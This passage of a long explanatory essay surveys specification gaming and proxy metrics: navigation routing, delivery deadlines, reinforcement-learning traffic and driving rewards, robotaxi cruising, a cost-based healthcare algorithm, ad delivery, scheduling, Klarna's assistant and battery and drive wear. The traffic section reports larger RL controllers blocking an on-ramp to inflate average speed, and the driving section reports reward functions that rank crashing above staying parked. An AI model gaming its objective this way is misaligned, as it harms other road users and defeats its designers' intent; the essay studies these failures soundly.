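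Cut-through routing may have started as specification gaming, but it no longer counts as that if a company knows about the harm and has left the objective alone. The routing may well have surprised the first designers of these apps. But Lorente Martínez argues that an accident becomes a design choice once a company knows about it and decides not to fix it, and the complaints are now years old. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets* describes mayors who wanted the apps to stick to highways and main roads. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how the apps choose routes, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has added a penalty for residential streets.

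### Delivery deadlines

Food-delivery platforms put time pressure on the rider. In China, platforms such as Meituan and Ele.me use software to predict how long each delivery should take, partly from past deliveries, and set the rider's deadline from that prediction. Riders who expect to lose money for being late save time by speeding, running red lights or riding against traffic. The software then uses their faster trips to predict later delivery times. If riders beat each deadline by 5% and the software reset the deadline to match, a 40-minute limit would fall to 38 minutes, then to about 36, and to about 24 after ten rounds.

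In September 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* published *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System*, an investigation of these commercial platforms. It reported that the maximum time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. It also cited Shanghai police figures showing that, on average, one delivery rider was killed or injured every two and a half days in the first half of 2017. These figures are consistent with the feedback loop but don't isolate its effect, because better dispatching and a denser network of riders would also shorten deliveries, and the number of riders was growing quickly.

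The software predicted delivery times from records that didn't show how riders had achieved them, so a trip through three red lights looked efficient. Managers, not the software, decided to use the predictions as deadlines, fine riders who missed them and compete with other platforms on speed. Without the fines, predictions that were too short would mostly have led to late deliveries.

The first responses left that arrangement in place. Ele.me said it would let customers offer to wait five or ten minutes longer, and Meituan promised riders eight minutes of flexibility. In July 2021 seven Chinese government bodies told platforms not to use the "strictest algorithm" as the standard for judging riders, and to relax delivery times to a reasonable level. Meituan later said it would phase out fines for lateness by the end of 2025. This change is more promising because it weakens the incentive that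 distorts the data. Extra minutes help immediately, but if riders still have reason to hurry, the software can use their faster delivery times to shorten the deadlines again.

### The blocked on-ramp

Two measures of traffic speed can diverge even when they look interchangeable. Laidlaw and colleagues' simulated cars, which blocked on-ramps to raise average traffic speed, have a precedent in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. In that paper, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used reinforcement learning to train a controller for self-driving cars joining a simulated highway among cars that drove like humans. The intended measure was average commute time, along with smooth driving. They replaced commute time with average velocity and varied the size of the controller's neural network.

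Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp, which kept the average speed higher but meant those cars never reached their destinations. For example, if 20 highway cars slow to 90 km/h to let one car in, and it joins them at that speed, the average is 90 km/h. If the car stays stopped on the ramp and the others drive at 100 km/h, the average is just over 95 km/h.

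Once the networks reached a certain size, velocity jumped and the true score fell sharply. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. Three of the four faulty metrics they tried in their traffic simulations produced one. The fourth, which gave too little weight to acceleration, did no damage. Finer control over a car's acceleration also lowered the true score while leaving the proxy about the same.

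These results came from simulations with metrics that the researchers had made faulty on purpose, so they can't show how often real traffic systems fail. The practical lesson is that a company could test a controller, find that it merges without obstructing other cars, then install a more capable version with the same objective and find that it blocks the ramp.

Pan and colleagues also describe a hypothetical city that monitors speeds only on highways because monitoring every road costs too much. A system trained on those readings would push congestion onto local streets. This is the same problem as the route planner's, but here it is caused by where the city put its sensors.

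### Rewards that prefer a crash

In self-driving research, an objective can be checked more directly by reading the formula and working out which outcomes it scores highest. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 19 research papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and examined ten of them closely. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the total reward for three trips: one that reaches its destination, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked.

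Most people would rather a car stayed parked than set off towards a certain crash, but Knox and colleagues found that seven of nine reward functions for self-driving cars ranked the crash higher. In the function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, a car earns one point per metre. On the one-kilometre trip the researchers assume, a car that crashes halfway earns 500 points for distance and three for the speed it gained. It loses two points for leaving its lane and 0.00002 of a point for total collision damage. The crash therefore scores about 501 points, while staying parked scores zero.

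The other two functions ranked the three trips correctly but accepted an extraordinary amount of risk. One of them, for crossing an intersection, deducts 0.01 points every fifth of a second, deducts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for arriving. A successful four-second crossing scores 0.8. Waiting until the 20-second limit scores −1, and crashing halfway scores −10.1. Let *p* be the chance of a successful crossing. Setting off has the same expected score as waiting when

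0.8*p* − 10.1(1 − *p*) = −1,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.835. The function therefore prefers driving to waiting even if the car crashes on nearly one attempt in six.

The strictest of the nine would allow a collision about every kilometre. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

Such lenient penalties are used because a beginner that crashes constantly will learn never to move if the penalty for a crash is too large. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper level as the driving improves. Few teams seem to have set their rewards so deliberately. All eight that described their process had adjusted the reward by trial and error and stopped once the car behaved acceptably, which can leave a bad formula unnoticed.

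These functions come from research in simulators, including one for a racing video game, and don't describe cars on the road. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had 6.0 collisions per million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, counting any contact however minor. A car that crashed as often as the strictest research function allows would have about 1.6 million collisions over the same distance. Waymo's cars clearly don't drive as though progress were worth that much risk. The audit is still a useful warning that experts can easily write a formula that rewards driving they would reject, and checking for this takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

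### Cruising instead of parking

Once a driverless car has dropped off its passenger, it no longer has the usual objective of saving time and instead needs to pass the time cheaply.

Millard-Ball (2019), in *The autonomous vehicle parking problem*, modelled this for privately owned driverless cars in downtown San Francisco, where drivers who paid for parking spent an average of $2.94 an hour. An empty car could pay for parking, look for free parking further out, go home or drive around until its owner called. Driving slowly is less efficient per kilometre but costs less per hour. On Millard-Ball's figures for electric cars, an hour of cruising costs $1.98 at 14 km/h, the average speed on the main downtown streets, and $0.48 at 2 km/h, so a car programmed to minimise the cost of cruising would seek out congested streets.

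The simulated cars did this by usually turning into the street with the slowest traffic at each junction, while avoiding streets close to complete gridlock. Without communicating, they ended up on the same streets and made the jams worse. About 4,000 cars, less than 15% of peak parking demand, were enough to bring cruising speeds below 2 km/h. At that speed, cruising was the cheapest option for 40% of all trips, or about two-thirds of the trips that had used paid parking.

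Congestion lowers the cost that the car is meant to minimise, so harm to other road users counts as an improvement instead of being ignored. An owner who saves several dollars may be content with this, in which case the car is doing what the owner wants at everybody else's expense.

The prediction is sensitive to its assumptions. If the cars don't seek out slow traffic, they cruise on only 6% of trips and park in free street spaces on most of the others. The model also assumes that parking prices and city rules don't change in response. Total driving to and within downtown more than doubles in the main scenario, but nearly all of the increase comes from extra trips that people make because parking has become so cheap. Cruising and the search for distant spaces add only 8%.

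Robotaxis now provide real data on empty driving, although they are shared fleets rather than private cars. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analysed the 86 million miles that Waymo reported in California from August 2023 to December 2025. Passengers were on board for 53.6% of them. The empty share fell as the service grew, then rose in 2026. Hubbard reports that it rose from 41.1% in the second quarter to 47.9% in the third, and that miles driven with no ride assigned increased by half while the number of rides fell by 3%.

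These figures don't confirm Millard-Ball's model. Some empty driving is unavoidable because the car has to reach its next passenger, and Abdelhalim cites an estimate of over 40% for services like Uber and Lyft. Hubbard suggests that Waymo's fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been preparing for new areas, or that the company was recovering from a pause in freeway service. The data don't show which explanation is right. Empty miles are also a poor way to detect cars that seek out jams, because such cars hardly move. By the end of 2025, Waymo's cars waited about 18 minutes between trips and drove about 2.8 empty miles per trip. A car crawling at 2 km/h for the whole wait would cover less than half a mile. Average speeds while waiting would be much better evidence.

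City rules can produce circling even when nobody is trying to avoid a fee. *The Robotaxi Curb Dilemma* (Hubbard, 2026) describes a simulation by researchers at UC Irvine and UC Berkeley of 1,700 robotaxis serving 68,000 trips a day in San Francisco. When a rule stopped the cars from waiting at the kerb, the software gave them short made-up trips around the areas where it expected demand. Hubbard writes that kerb access cut total driving by nearly 60%, while the researcher Michael Hyland says the ban raised it by 60%. These figures don't match, since reversing a 60% cut would take a 150% rise. The direction of the effect, which Hyland calls "kind of obvious", is more certain than its size. Waymo suggested the study and helped design the experiments, but Hyland says the researchers made the final choices and used no Waymo data.

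Kucera (2026), in *San Francisco Should Not Give Free Curb Space to Waymo*, objects that free kerb space would suit Waymo but residents pay for that space, and one of the world's most valuable companies should not get it for nothing. Millard-Ball's argument against subsidised parking on the edge of downtown also counts against free kerb space, since cheaper storage for empty cars encourages more car trips. Millard-Ball would instead charge vehicles for the time they occupy the street, whether parked or moving, with a second charge for distance or energy. If parking costs $4 an hour and cruising costs $0.48, charging cruising cars $3.52 an hour removes the saving. A charge for distance alone would increase the incentive to drive as slowly as possible.

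## Cost as the target: healthcare, advertising, staffing and customer service

Companies record their spending in detail, so cost is an easy target to give software. Designers sometimes use it as a stand-in for something harder to measure, such as how ill a patient is. The best-documented example is a healthcare algorithm. In other cases a company does want lower costs, but achieves them by letting something it doesn't measure get worse. This has happened in job advertising, shop staffing and customer service.

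### Health spending as a stand-in for illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to decide which patients to offer a place. Industry estimates suggest that such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

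Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used of these tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They obtained its scores for 6,079 primary care patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They also had the patients' insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results, and knew what the developers had trained the software to predict. Outsiders almost never get all of this information. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

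Two patients with the same score should be about equally ill, but at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse anaemia and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score. The researchers calculated that the difference in blood-sugar control alone corresponds to a 30% difference in death rates.

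Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer cutoff to find out how many places this affected. They replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Its inputs did not include race, and its predictions were good. At any given score, Black and white patients went on to cost roughly the same. In the top 5% of scores, for example, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But spending understated how ill Black patients were. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients.

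Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending. Poorer patients can find it hard to get to a clinic or take time off work, even when they have insurance, as everyone in the study did. They also point to relations between doctors and patients, citing a trial in which Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when they were randomly assigned a Black doctor.

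Better predictions of spending would not have helped. Suppose each chronic condition adds $2,000 to a patient's yearly spending, but spending on one group is $2,000 lower at every level of illness. A patient in the higher-spending group reaches $8,000 with four conditions, while a patient in the other group needs five. A perfect predictor of spending would give these two patients the same score. Because the gap is in the label, which is spending itself, a more accurate model reproduces it more closely.

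This also explains how routine testing could miss the problem. The Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that conventional validity checks would have approved cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) argues more generally that predicting a recorded target accurately doesn't establish that it is the right target. The same forecast can still be useful to an insurer setting prices, because the insurer needs to know what patients will cost.

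Adding more data can even make a model that predicts spending a worse guide to medical need. Suppose two patients have had the same past spending, but one lives beside a specialist clinic. That patient probably reached the same total with less illness, because care was easier to get. Living near the clinic therefore predicts lower need but higher future spending, so a model that uses this information will predict spending more accurately while ranking the less sick patient higher.

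Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove a general version of this, using arrests as a proxy for crime as their main example. Adding a feature to a model trained on a proxy changes the average squared error on the true outcome by *V* − 2*K*. Here *V* is the extra variation in the proxy that the feature explains. *K* is the average covariance between the new predictions and the true outcome, among people who are alike on the other features. *V* is never negative, so any feature that alters the predictions increases the error if *K* is zero or below. A developer who has only the proxy can't calculate *K*, and has to reason about how the proxy came to be recorded.

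### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. "Avoidable cost" means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays. The table shows the share of all spending and of all active chronic conditions among the patients each model scored at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of spending | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
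|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubles the share of Black patients among those selected. The patients selected also account for about 40% more of the illness, but about a quarter less of the spending. A team that compared the models only on spending would have chosen the total-cost model and had no reason to doubt it.

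After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the software's maker, which repeated it on 3.7 million commercially insured patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested keeping the model and its inputs but replacing the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. In a test, this reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The two sides hoped to build the change into a later version, so the 84% doesn't measure a change in the care that patients received.

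Doctors reviewed the software's suggestions, a common safeguard for such systems, but they mostly followed the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have produced 29.2%.

A developer may be able to catch a bad label much earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a method that compares possible labels before anyone builds the full model. It identified the least biased of the three labels using data from 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data. But the developer still has to collect the alternative labels, and cost is popular partly because it saves that work. As Obermeyer told Scientific American, spending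 figures are available in many datasets and need no cleaning.

### What the software's maker disputed

Press reports identified the tool as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group's Optum business. New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth in October 2019, telling it to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. UnitedHealth replied in a statement, reported in the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, that the researchers had confirmed that the model predicted cost well, "which is what it was designed to do". Optum told Healthcare Finance News that the researchers' conclusions were misleading because the cost model was only one of many pieces of information used to select patients.

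Optum has a point about responsibility. If it sold a forecast of spending and a hospital treated the forecast as a measure of illness, the hospital made the mistake. But at the hospital in the study, a high enough score alone was enough to put a patient forward, so other information had little chance to correct it. Obermeyer and colleagues also describe the algorithm's stated goal as predicting complex health needs. Optum's willingness to work on a new label is fairly good evidence that it didn't want this result, which would make the case specification gaming. Like Amazon's résumé tool, the model accurately learned the wrong target rather than finding a trick.

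Cost may have been part of the goal rather than a stand-in for it. The programmes exist partly to save money, which gives a developer a sensible reason to look for expensive patients. But they save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on things like primary care. Avoidable cost is therefore a better target than total cost, even for a hospital that cares only about its budget. The highest-scoring group in the model trained on avoidable cost accounted for 21.5% of avoidable costs, compared with 18.7% for the total-cost model, and included 50% more Black patients.

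### A job advertisement that fewer women saw

People argued about what the health algorithm's designers had wanted. Intent is easier to establish in a field test of online advertising, because the advertisement's intended audience was explicit from the start. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) studied how an algorithm delivered an advertisement for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The advertisement ran in about 190 countries with gender-neutral settings, yet fewer women than men saw it.

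Computer scientists had already documented this kind of skewed advertising, but its cause was hard to determine from outside. The algorithm might have learned to discriminate from its data or from its users' behaviour. Lambrecht and Tucker found an explanation in advertising prices. Advertisers prize younger women as an audience, which makes them more expensive to reach, so software designed to get the most from a budget buys more of the cheaper views. The researchers found the same pattern on other major digital platforms.

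Suppose, in a simplified auction, that 1,000 men and 1,000 women are online and an employer bids one cent for each view of its job advertisement. Other advertisers bid more than a cent for 400 of the men and 600 of the women. The employer wins the rest, so 600 men and 400 women see the advertisement, even though the employer bid the same amount for everyone. The gap widens if the software also shifts money towards whichever group is cheaper to reach.

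Hiding each viewer's gender from the delivery software might not solve the problem, because the difference is in the prices. Similarly, leaving race out of the health algorithm did not remove the gap already present in the spending.

In this example, showing the ad to equal numbers of men and women costs more. To reach 500 of each, the advertiser gives up 100 views by men and outbids its rivals for another 100 views by women. If those extra views cost two cents each, the bill for 1,000 views rises from $10 to $11. That is 10% worse on the metric the software is optimising, so the software won't balance the audience unless someone imposes balance as a constraint. The platform can do this more easily than the advertiser, because rules against discrimination in hiring can make it risky for an employer to choose its audience by sex, even for a good reason.

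Whether the case counts as specification gaming depends on whose intent matters. The advertiser wanted neutral delivery, but the platform wrote the objective. The platform presumably wanted advertisers to get as much as possible for their money, and they did. Its designers may well have disliked the result for job advertisements, but the field test can't establish that.

Lambrecht and Tucker describe the delivery as "apparently discriminatory" because their explanation doesn't require anyone to prefer men for the jobs. That is a fair description of the cause, but the effect is the same for a woman who would have applied and never saw the advertisement. A regulator who judges by results could reasonably call the delivery discriminatory.

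### Unstable shifts at Gap

In shops, the unmeasured quality may be the regularity of employees' hours. Many American retailers change their employees' shifts from day to day and week to week. The usual reasoning is that customer numbers fluctuate, so matching staffing to expected demand avoids paying idle employees. Scheduling software makes it easier to match them closely. The wage bill shows the hours saved immediately, but it doesn't record whether employees stop making an effort or arrive late because their shifts changed.

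Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, tested more stable schedules with the clothing retailer Gap. According to Bauld (2018), the University of Chicago called it the first randomised controlled experiment designed to make schedules more stable in low-wage hourly jobs. The experiment ran in 28 stores in San Francisco and Chicago from November 2015 to August 2016, and 19 of them adopted the new practices. In those 19 stores, shifts had fixed start and end times, and employees worked the same shifts each week. Managers also guaranteed a core group a minimum number of hours, and employees could swap shifts through an app.

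The first results, published in 2018, were a 7% rise in median sales and a 5% rise in labour productivity. Equitable Growth's *Stable work hours for U.S. workers are a hidden source of profits* reports that the 19 stores took $2.9 million in extra revenue over 35 weeks, or about $4,400 per store per week. The article calls the 7% a rise in profits, but the figure is for sales.

A later paper in *Management Science* gave a smaller estimate of the rise in sales. According to Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity*, sales rose by 3.3% and labour use fell by 1.8%, which together raised productivity by 5.1%. The gains came from employees working harder and being late less often. These figures are safer to use because they come from an intent-to-treat analysis, which compares stores by the group they were assigned to,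 however well their managers carried out the changes.

Suppose a store sells $100,000 of clothes a week, pays $15,000 in wages and keeps 40% of each sale after paying for the stock. On the later estimates, stable shifts would add $3,300 in weekly sales, worth $1,320 to the store, and save $270 in wages. Someone who judged the schedule by the wage bill alone would see about a sixth of the benefit. They also couldn't tell that the old schedule was losing sales, because payroll records don't include customers who leave without buying.

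The fall in labour use is surprising. Gap did not face the delivery firm's trade-off, because steadier hours improved both sales and labour costs. The old schedules were therefore not minimising cost, at least over ten months. They look more like poor optimisation based on a wrong assumption about how people respond to unpredictable work. The problem also differs from the one in Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model because the neglect was by the employer, not by employees ignoring whatever their pay doesn't reward.

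The trial tested a set of working practices and did not compare scheduling programs, so it is only indirect evidence about software. It does estimate the value of stable schedules, which a scheduling objective can easily omit. Soon's *What Happened When a Retailer Randomized Stable Scheduling?*, a 2026 review, accepts that the design shows cause and effect but warns that the result is narrower than the headline suggests. The stores belonged to one company in two large cities. The practices were also introduced as a bundle, so it is hard to tell which of them produced the effect. A retailer that copied only the shift-swapping app might gain very little.

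The trial suggests that a good part of the variation in workers' hours was avoidable, although retailers have generally blamed it on unstable demand. When the results came out, HuffPost reported that Gap had not committed to stable scheduling.

### Klarna's customer service

The Gap trial had a comparison group, but there is none that outsiders can examine for Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company that cut the cost of its customer service. Most of the evidence about quality therefore comes from what its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, has told reporters.

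In early 2024 Klarna introduced an assistant built on OpenAI's technology. It handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats, which Klarna said was equivalent to the work of 700 agents. Over the preceding year the workforce had fallen from 5,000 to 3,800 because Klarna did not replace people who left. Finextra reports that Klarna's chief executive, Siemiatkowski, hoped to reduce it to 2,000, largely through AI.

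In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began a pilot in which customer-service workers log in remotely when needed, much as Uber drivers do. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Siemiatkowski hoped this arrangement would eventually replace Klarna's few thousand outsourced agents. He also promised that any customer who wanted a human could always reach one.

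That promise limits cost-cutting, but Klarna could still keep the assistant and go on reducing costs elsewhere. How much it protects customers depends on details such as queue length, since a company can offer everyone a human agent and still make the wait so long that most people give up.

Commentators disagree about how much Klarna changed its mind. Gizmodo treated the remarks as an admission of failure and wrote that the assistant had been doing the work of "700 really bad agents". CX Today's *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* argued that the company was refining its use of AI. The second reading fits the facts better, since a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Klarna was still not replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelance agents for its outsourcing division.

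It is harder to say how bad the service became, because "lower quality" is an executive's judgement, not a measurement. It also appears to conflict with earlier claims. *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, says that the assistant achieved better results than the previous human-only system. Both accounts could be true if the assistant was good at routine questions and poor at difficult ones. Suppose 90% of queries are simple and satisfaction with them rises from 80 to 84 out of 100, while satisfaction with the difficult 10% falls from 70 to 45. The average still rises, from 79 to about 80. A company that monitored the average would conclude that quality had improved, even though customers with difficult problems, such as disputed payments, were getting much worse service.

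CX Today recommends that AI answer routine questions about orders and policies, and that people handle disputes, complaints and distressed customers. Klarna has moved in roughly this direction. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that Siemiatkowski planned in mid-2025 to use people for VIP service and AI for the easy questions. This may suit the business, but the customers with difficult problems are often not the most valuable ones.

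At Klarna, managers did most of the optimising, so it is not a clean case of specification gaming. They chose a cheaper way to answer customers and judged it mainly by its cost. There is no sign that anyone trained the assistant to save money. If it gave a poor answer to a complicated dispute, that was more likely because it wasn't good enough at disputes. The case is closer to the Goodhart's law examples in which people pursue a number themselves, except that Klarna's managers could see what they were giving up and later said so.

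By 2026 Klarna was relying on AI more than before. Sacra puts the assistant's work in early 2026 at the equivalent of more than 850 full-time agents, up from 700. In November the company opened a waiting list for a separate personal assistant on WhatsApp and iMessage, which Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) says can find the best product and price and buy it for the customer. The 850 figure measures how much work the customer service assistant does, so it would be just as high if some of that work came from customers returning because the first answer hadn't solved their problem.

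## Energy use, wear and equipment life

Machines wear out as they run, but neither electricity bills nor sales ledgers include that wear. The savings show up this month, while the worn part may not need replacing for years. Software that minimises energy use or maximises revenue will therefore wear out the equipment whenever that improves its metric. The opposite mistake is to protect a machine so carefully that it lasts for years but does too little for its owner.

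Energy use and equipment wear have less public documentation than the other metrics. The only detailed account of live trials comes from the cooling plants of two large buildings. The rest consists of simulations, bug reports, forum posts and company statements, and none of it shows how often commercial equipment fails early because of a badly chosen objective.

### Batteries that trade electricity

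Owners of grid batteries make money by charging them when electricity is cheap and selling the power when it is expensive. Suppose each cycle of charging and discharging earns $8 but causes $10 of battery wear. A program that counts only trading income records a gain of $8 when the owner has lost $2, and it will make the trade as often as it can.

Leaving out wear also makes unprofitable trades look profitable. Suppose each cycle uses up 10 of battery value, and earns 8 on 200 days of the year and 15 on another 100. Trading on all 300 days brings in 3,100 and uses up 3,000, for a profit of 100. A program that subtracts 10 for each cycle trades only on the 100 better days. It brings in 1,500 and uses up 1,000, for a profit of 500 on less than half the income.

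In *Factoring the Cycle Aging Cost of Batteries Participating in Electricity Markets*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern with real prices. They simulated a 12.5-megawatt-hour lithium-ion battery trading in New England throughout 2015. One market changed its price every five minutes, and the other set steadier hourly prices a day ahead. The table gives annual income, annual profit after wear, and how long the battery would last.

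| Treatment of wear | Five-minute income | Five-minute profit | Battery life | Day-ahead income | Day-ahead profit | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | $789,300 | −$2,101,300 | 1.1 years | $138,800 | −$775,000 | 2.9 years |
| Flat rate | $303,800 | $222,500 | 8.2 years | $0 | $0 | 10.0 years |
| Rate rising with depth | $372,300 | $276,300 | 8.0 years | $21,300 | $10,000 | 9.7 years |

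Counting wear properly in the five-minute market cut income by just over half and wear by 97%. Wear fell more than income because deep cycles do far more damage than shallow ones. Xu and colleagues cite a small cell that lasts for 500 full cycles, or for more than 50,000 cycles that each use a tenth of its capacity, so shallow cycling gets ten times as much energy out of it. A flat rate for wear overstates the cost of shallow cycles. In the day-ahead market, it made every trade look unprofitable, and the battery sat idle for its whole ten-year shelf life.

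The simulation gave the software perfect price forecasts, so a real battery would earn less. The results also don't show that any company runs its batteries without counting wear. Xu and colleagues note that earlier economic studies typically assumed a fixed battery life and a negligible running cost, so the omission was common at least in research. *Impact of Battery Degradation on Market Participation of Utility-Scale Batteries* (2020) similarly reports that its simulated battery used all its capacity in deep cycles when wear was left out, but hardly traded when wear was included.

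The charge for wear is hard to set because it is itself a proxy metric. In *Depreciation Cost is a Poor Proxy for Revenue Lost to Aging*, Kumtepeli, Hesse and colleagues (2024) describe the usual method, which spreads the purchase price over the capacity the battery can lose before it needs replacing. If a $1,000 battery reaches the end of its life after losing 20% of its capacity, each percentage point costs $50. But if the battery would earn $6,000 over its life, each point lost gives up about $300 of income, and a program that charges only $50 will wear the battery out on trades that earn less than the income they give up.

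In simulations by Kumtepeli and colleagues, the most profitable charge for battery wear was about six times the usual figure at zero interest and about three times at 5% interest. A badly matched charge could cut lifetime profit by 30–50% even though the software had an exact model of how the battery aged, so a better ageing model would not have prevented the loss. They suggest updating the charge using the past year's income per unit of wear. In their test this came within 0.03% of the best profit, but it relies on future prices resembling past ones.

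### Hard drives that kept parking

A hard drive reads data with heads that hover just above spinning disks. When the drive is idle, it can move the heads to a parking position, which saves power and protects the disks from knocks. Each parking and return is a load cycle, and manufacturers typically rate a drive for 300,000 or 600,000 of them.

If a drive parks its heads after eight idle seconds and the operating system accesses the disk every ten seconds, the heads park 360 times an hour, and the drive reaches 600,000 cycles after about 69 days of continuous running. The heads are parked for at most two seconds in every ten, so this saves little power.

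Owners reported rates almost as high. Schintgen's bug report for Ubuntu, a Linux operating system, *High frequency of load/unload cycles on some hard disks may shorten lifetime*, collected many such cases. One laptop had logged over 7,000 cycles in 100 hours, and another was adding 200 to 280 an hour. Ursulin (2008), in *Western Digital GreenPower drives and Linux*, found 10,233 cycles on a new drive after 66 hours and calculated that it would reach its design limit in about 80 days. StorageReview's *How to Stop Excessive Load Cycles* gives the default timer on Western Digital's drives as eight seconds.

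According to the bug report, the problem came from a combination of drives that parked quickly, software that touched the disk often, a limited number of rated cycles, and operating systems that didn't adjust the drive's settings to suit. A short timer makes sense on a drive that is idle for long stretches. It also makes more sense when a laptop is on battery power, because someone is more likely to be carrying it, so Ubuntu's fix stopped the parking by default only when the computer was plugged in.

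It is much less clear how many drives failed early. *Known issues*, a page by Linux developers on the kernel's ATA wiki, says the parking significantly shortens drives' lives, but also that moderate parking is normal and people shouldn't disable power saving without good reason. *New WD30EFRX Red Drive Idle3 Timer Set to 8 Seconds*, a thread on the WD Community forum, includes Western Digital's response. The company blamed software that woke its drives too often, acknowledged that this cancelled the power saving, and said the extra cycles were within design margins for a typical desktop user. One customer quoted its support staff as saying they had no reports of failures from load cycles.

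The storage company Backblaze had worse experiences with two low-power models. Backblaze's *What Hard Drive Should I Buy?* reports that these drives kept stopping their disks and immediately restarting them, which the company thought caused a lot of wear. But it also suspected vibration, and stopping the disks is different from parking the heads. The cycle counts are solid evidence of unnecessary wear, but they don't show that many drives failed.

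The remedy was a longer wait before parking. The customer on Western Digital's forum had seen 1,200 cycles in the first day, but only one or two a week after raising the timer from eight seconds to 300. Western Digital's *WD Red SMART load/Unload utility 3.5" Drive* (2013), released that December, made drives in the WD Red range wait longer before parking. This suggests that the company did not want such frequent parking, whatever it thought of the risk. The case falls just outside specification gaming, because a fixed timer neither searches for better settings nor learns them. Engineers chose the number based on an assumption about idle time that turned out to be wrong for many computers.

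### Apple's slowing of older iPhones

Apple's handling of aged iPhone batteries is the reverse case, in which software kept the equipment running but made it slower. Lithium-ion batteries become less able to supply sudden bursts of current as they age. If the processor demands more than the battery can deliver, the phone shuts down. Starting with version 10.2.1 of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, Apple's software prevented these shutdowns by limiting the processor's speed on phones with older batteries.

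Apple did not tell customers that it was slowing older iPhones, and many accused it of doing so to sell new ones, as recounted in MacStories' *Apple Apologizes for Poor Communication About iPhone Throttling*. In *Yes, Apple Is Slowing Down Your Old iPhone*, Gray (2017) reported Apple's reply that it wanted to give customers the best experience, including performance and the life of their devices. In an apology quoted by Fortune (2017), the company said it would never deliberately shorten a product's life or degrade it to drive upgrades.

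This is a boundary case because Apple chose the trade-off. Its engineers decided that a slower phone was better than one that switched itself off, and the software did what they intended. If Apple had trained a program to minimise shutdowns and it had learned to do so by slowing the phone, the same behaviour might well have counted as specification gaming.

Apple's response suggests that it regretted the secrecy more than the slowing. It cut the price of a replacement battery from $79 to $29 and, according to *Apple’s Message to Customers About iPhone Batteries and Performance*, promised an update that would let users see the condition of their battery. These were sensible remedies. Many owners would probably have preferred a slower phone to one that shut down without warning, but an owner who didn't know the battery was the cause could easily have bought a new phone instead of a new battery.

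### Cooling plants with 83 constraints

Companies can also try to protect equipment with constraints, but trials of a commercial cooling controller show that this takes a lot of work. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the controller, which DeepMind and Google tested with Trane, a supplier of building management systems. The controller ran the chillers, pumps and cooling towers that supply cold water for air conditioning, and its objective was to use as little energy as possible.

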